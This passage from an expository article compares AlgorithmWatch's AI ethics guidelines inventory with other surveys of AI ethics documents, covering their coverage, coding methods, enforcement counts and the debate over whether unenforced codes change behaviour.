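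The inventory stops in April 2020, so it cannot show whether enforcement became more common afterwards. Its share of binding agreements describes the first wave of guidelines, and a fair comparison would require collecting and classifying later documents in the same way.

Other organisations run databases that partly overlap with the inventory. OECD.AI, the OECD's policy observatory, collects national AI strategies and policies and arranges them by country. Rochel cited its dashboards alongside the inventory in the Tilburg Law Review. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University runs AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents with a strong focus on the United States. Both mainly cover what public authorities do, so they are better places to look up current rules. Neither directly replaces the inventory, which listed the pledges of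 companies, trade unions and campaign groups alongside those of governments.

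## How researchers used the inventory and what other surveys found

Some researchers cited the inventory only to show how many guidelines there were. *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article in an IEEE magazine, mentioned its "over 150" frameworks. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, pointed to it as an overview but took most of his own 41 documents from a Harvard collection. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, made much fuller use of it by building a new dataset from its entries.

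### The survey built on the inventory

Corrêa and colleagues, most of them at a university in Porto Alegre, Brazil, combined AlgorithmWatch's 167 documents with 90 from another online collection, Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles. They removed duplicates, searched the web for more and ended up with 200 documents from 37 countries. They did not report how many of the 200 came from the inventory.

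Ten researchers divided up the documents and recorded the issuer, country, year and principles of each. One member then read all 200 and assigned them to categories, and the team settled doubtful cases together. This kept the coding consistent, but without a second, independent coding, readers cannot tell how often another coder would have disagreed.

The team found that 56 per cent of the documents only made recommendations, 24 per cent proposed self-regulation and 20 per cent proposed regulation by a state. In terms of legal force, 98 per cent contained soft law and 4.5 per cent contained stricter rules, such as prohibitions. These last two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least five documents must have contained both.

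The 4.5 per cent is close to the share of binding agreements in the inventory, just under 5 per cent, but the two figures mostly describe different documents. All nine documents that Corrêa and colleagues counted came from governments, six of them from Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Only three of AlgorithmWatch's eight binding agreements are government documents, so at most three could be in both groups. Corrêa and colleagues asked whether a document proposed legally binding rules, whereas AlgorithmWatch asked whether the issuer could penalise those who ignored it, so a company code with penalties would count only for AlgorithmWatch.

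The 20 per cent figure for state regulation is even less comparable, because it includes government guidelines with no legal force. AlgorithmWatch would list most of those as recommendations, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the share of recommendations in its archive (69 per cent) and in the later sample (56 per cent).

The inventory's country labels also seem to have misled Corrêa and colleagues. They wrote that it listed no documents from Latin America, although it includes the IA Latam declaration, which they discuss elsewhere in their article.

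### Teaching and newer surveys

Queen Mary University of London has used the inventory in teaching. In an assignment sheet titled *AI Ethical Codes & Guidelines (ECG) Report*, it directed students to the website and listed ranges of entry numbers next to their names. For each guideline, the students had to find details such as its purpose, launch date, developers and related laws. Much of this information was not in the inventory's labels, so the students had to open the documents.

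Researchers who want recent documents have to look elsewhere. For *The Digital Trust Radar* (2025), Jäger, Karg and colleagues ran their own keyword search in English and German between October 2023 and March 2024. They kept 78 documents, of which 24 dated from 2023 and only ten from 2017 to 2019, the years that dominate the inventory. Sixty-one were non-binding guidelines or recommendations, and one was a law, the EU's AI Act. Non-binding texts thus still seemed to be the norm four years after AlgorithmWatch stopped updating its list.

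*Governing AI in the World of Work* uses language models to analyse the text of a larger collection of 245 guidelines. Most raised concerns about labour, but only a small minority mentioned the International Labour Organization or its standards. Researchers could not find this with the inventory's filters, which cover a document's issuer and form but not its content.

### Two ways of finding documents

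AlgorithmWatch relied on its staff's search and an open form. Jobin and colleagues followed a written protocol, so readers can see where each of their 84 documents came from. They found 27 through pages of links. They then entered six search terms into Google and checked the first 200 results for each, 1,200 in all, which added 28 documents. They found 17 more in the references of documents they already had and 12 while monitoring new publications.

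Other researchers can repeat a search like this and see what it was likely to miss. For example, Jobin and colleagues could read five languages, but their six search terms were all in English, and they acknowledged that their sample might lean towards English. An open form can bring in documents that an English search would miss, but only if people who know of those documents also know about the form.

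A survey's results also depend on which documents it includes. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) left out most corporate policies, so its sample is of little use for comparing companies with other issuers. The three larger surveys included them and found similar shares. Companies issued 23 per cent of the documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey and 24 per cent in Corrêa and colleagues', and the private sector accounts for 25 per cent of AlgorithmWatch's entries.

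The surveys differ more on geography, as the shares for three countries show.

| Survey | Documents | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 24% | 17% | 4% |
| AlgorithmWatch | 167 | 26% | 11% | 12% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| Jäger and colleagues | 78 | 19% | 4% | 13% |

Germany's share in Jobin and colleagues' list is about a third of its share in the two lists whose compilers searched in German or worked in Germany. Germany's share is also high in Corrêa and colleagues' sample, but they started from AlgorithmWatch's entries. Some of the difference may come from German documents published after April 2019, when Jobin and colleagues stopped searching. Even so, the pattern supports the suspicion that a team's languages affect which countries appear to be active.

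The scarcity of documents from the global South is more consistent across surveys. Jobin and colleagues found no national documents from Africa or South America. In Corrêa and colleagues' sample, which included texts in Portuguese and Spanish, South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5 per cent of the documents. Corrêa's team was Brazilian and well placed to notice Latin American guidelines, so its result is better evidence of a real imbalance than AlgorithmWatch's count.

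Lists of guidelines are a poor measure of where people work on AI or debate its ethics. Corrêa and colleagues pointed to African research on AI ethics that had not taken the form of guidelines. They also noted that China published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019, about 102,000 against 74,000, but accounted for only 5.5 per cent of the documents they reviewed.

### How independent the surveys are

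Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence if one copied from another. Corrêa and colleagues' results are clearly not independent of the inventory. Jobin and colleagues started their survey separately, since AlgorithmWatch's list was not among the four pages of links they used, but AlgorithmWatch may later have drawn on their work.

At least twenty of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents are also in the archive. That overlap alone is weak evidence of a link between the two lists, because two teams looking for AI guidelines in 2019 would both have found Google's principles and the OpenAI Charter. Stronger evidence is that the same misspelling of "intelligenza" appears in both lists, in the title of an Italian government paper given as "L'intelligenzia artificiale".

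The archive's three duplicates also suggest that AlgorithmWatch's staff added documents from the published survey by Jobin and colleagues without noticing that they already had them under other names. In each pair, one entry gives the issuer's name exactly as the survey did: "Internet Society", "Mission Villani" and "W20". This would also be consistent with the list's growth after October 2019, which consisted mostly of older documents. But a shared source or a contributor could have produced the same pattern.

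Any copying would make the agreement on countries and sectors weaker evidence. It would matter less for enforcement, because Jobin and colleagues did not count enforcement mechanisms, so AlgorithmWatch's staff had to judge for themselves whether guidelines had them. The staff had also noticed the lack of mechanisms at the inventory's launch in April 2019, months before the survey appeared in a journal. But the survey can't confirm their finding, since Jobin and colleagues wrote only that it remained unclear who should enforce ethical oversight.

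### Why another survey found more enforcement

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University counted mechanisms in a database of 634 soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, which they presented in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation, a much higher share than Haas and Gießler found, whose ten documents were about 6 per cent of their list. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports the same result as about two-thirds having no public mechanism.

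Most of the gap probably comes from the words "or implementation". *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same database on the OECD's AI policy site, includes third-party verification in its list of mechanisms, but also staff training, a budget, indicators, an internal committee and a commitment from top management. Gutierrez and Marchant would therefore count a company as having a mechanism if it trained its engineers in its AI principles. AlgorithmWatch would classify the same principles as a voluntary commitment unless the company also had some way to deal with violations.

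The two collections also contain different kinds of document. Gutierrez and Marchant included 60 standards, 23 professional guidelines or codes of conduct, 21 partnerships, 16 certification or voluntary programmes and 12 voluntary moratoria or bans. Many of these probably have their own procedures. The other 502 programmes were principles, recommendations or strategies, which are more like most of AlgorithmWatch's entries.

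This difference cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 132 programmes of the first kind had a mechanism, about 58 of the other 502 would also need one to bring the overall share to 30 per cent. That is nearly 12 per cent of the 502, about twice AlgorithmWatch's share. The broader definition must account for at least part of the rest, unless AlgorithmWatch missed many mechanisms.

Gutierrez and Marchant also defined soft law as programmes that the government cannot directly enforce. On a strict reading, this definition would exclude Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, one of the inventory's clearest binding agreements. Rochel similarly concluded from legal theory that whether an AI guideline counts as soft law depends on one's starting view of international law.

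The two percentages are compatible because few issuers described a way to penalise violations, but considerably more described some way of putting their principles into practice. Haas and Gießler had complained that both were lacking. Gutierrez and Marchant's figure for putting principles into practice is better evidence than a general impression of the texts. It is also somewhat more encouraging, although most programmes still described no way of doing so.

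### Whether a code changes decisions

All these surveys count what documents contain, so they cannot show whether anyone behaves differently as a result. A company may never use the ethics board its code describes, and an engineer may take a guideline seriously even though nobody enforces it. To find out, researchers have to observe decisions made with and without a guideline.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the general code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) affects ethical decisions. This code is a different document from the statement on algorithms in the inventory. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told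 about half of the participants that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. Two resembled well-known scandals, one of which was Volkswagen's use of software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection.

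McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result was the same when they left out two students who had apparently not spent enough time on the code.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the scenario on user data, 28 per cent of the students who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 44 per cent of the other students. Among the professionals, the figures were 31 and 39 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 11 scenarios some gaps will appear by chance.

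The comparison also made an effect harder to detect, because the control group had heard that the company valued ethics. The experiment shows only that adding a specific code to that message made no detectable difference, which does not establish that codes have no effect. It also did not test enforcement, which would have required a third group who believed that the company punished violations.

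Earlier experiments in other fields were more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cited six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, by Cleek and Leonard. All of these studies used simulated decisions, so they may not predict what people do when a deadline or a manager puts pressure on them to ignore the code.

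An unplanned result suggests that knowing about a real scandal may also influence developers. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of them said they would write the test-evading software. Students who did not mention the case were significantly more willing to write it. However, students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics.

### The dispute over unenforced guidelines

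Critics charge that unenforced guidelines are useless and, separately, that they do harm by making a company look responsible and weakening the case for a law. At the launch, AlgorithmWatch presumed window-dressing but did not go as far as either charge. Haas and Gießler only asked whether guidelines might do harm.

The experiments on codes had conflicting results, so they give only limited support to the charge that codes are useless. The charge that codes do harm is harder to test, because it requires knowing what legislators would have done if companies had promised nothing. Corrêa and colleagues did not attempt this, but they found it alarming that companies and governments had equal weight in their sample, and called for laws with measurable requirements. A study of 112 documents gives some reason for their concern. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the study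 found that private-sector documents covered a narrower range of ethical issues and engaged less with law and regulation.

According to Corrêa and colleagues, Elizabeth Seger argues that principles are useful early in discussions about regulation and help bring a society's cultural context into new rules. On this view, it is a mistake to judge a guideline by its penalties, because its purpose is to prepare the rules that will carry penalties.

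The European Union provides the best example. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights back to the expert group's 2019 guidelines. The guidelines had no legal force but seem to have influenced an enforceable law. However, legislators might have adopted similar requirements anyway, and the law followed only in 2024.

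This defence works better for recommendations than for companies' promises. The expert group was advising the European Commission, so its guidelines had a direct route to legislation. A company that publishes principles for its own products usually has not asked for them to become law, and may hope to avoid legislation. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created an age-rating system to keep the government from intervening. But that example is also evidence that voluntary rules can be useful, because the threat of a law gave the publishers a reason to set up a working system.

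Organisations can also enforce guidelines they did not write. *Soft law 2.0* suggests that insurers, funding bodies and leading journals could make compliance a condition of coverage, grants or publication. AlgorithmWatch's classification would miss this because it is based only on what the issuer can do. If a research funder refused grants to applicants who ignored an NGO's guidelines, the inventory would still list those guidelines as a recommendation.
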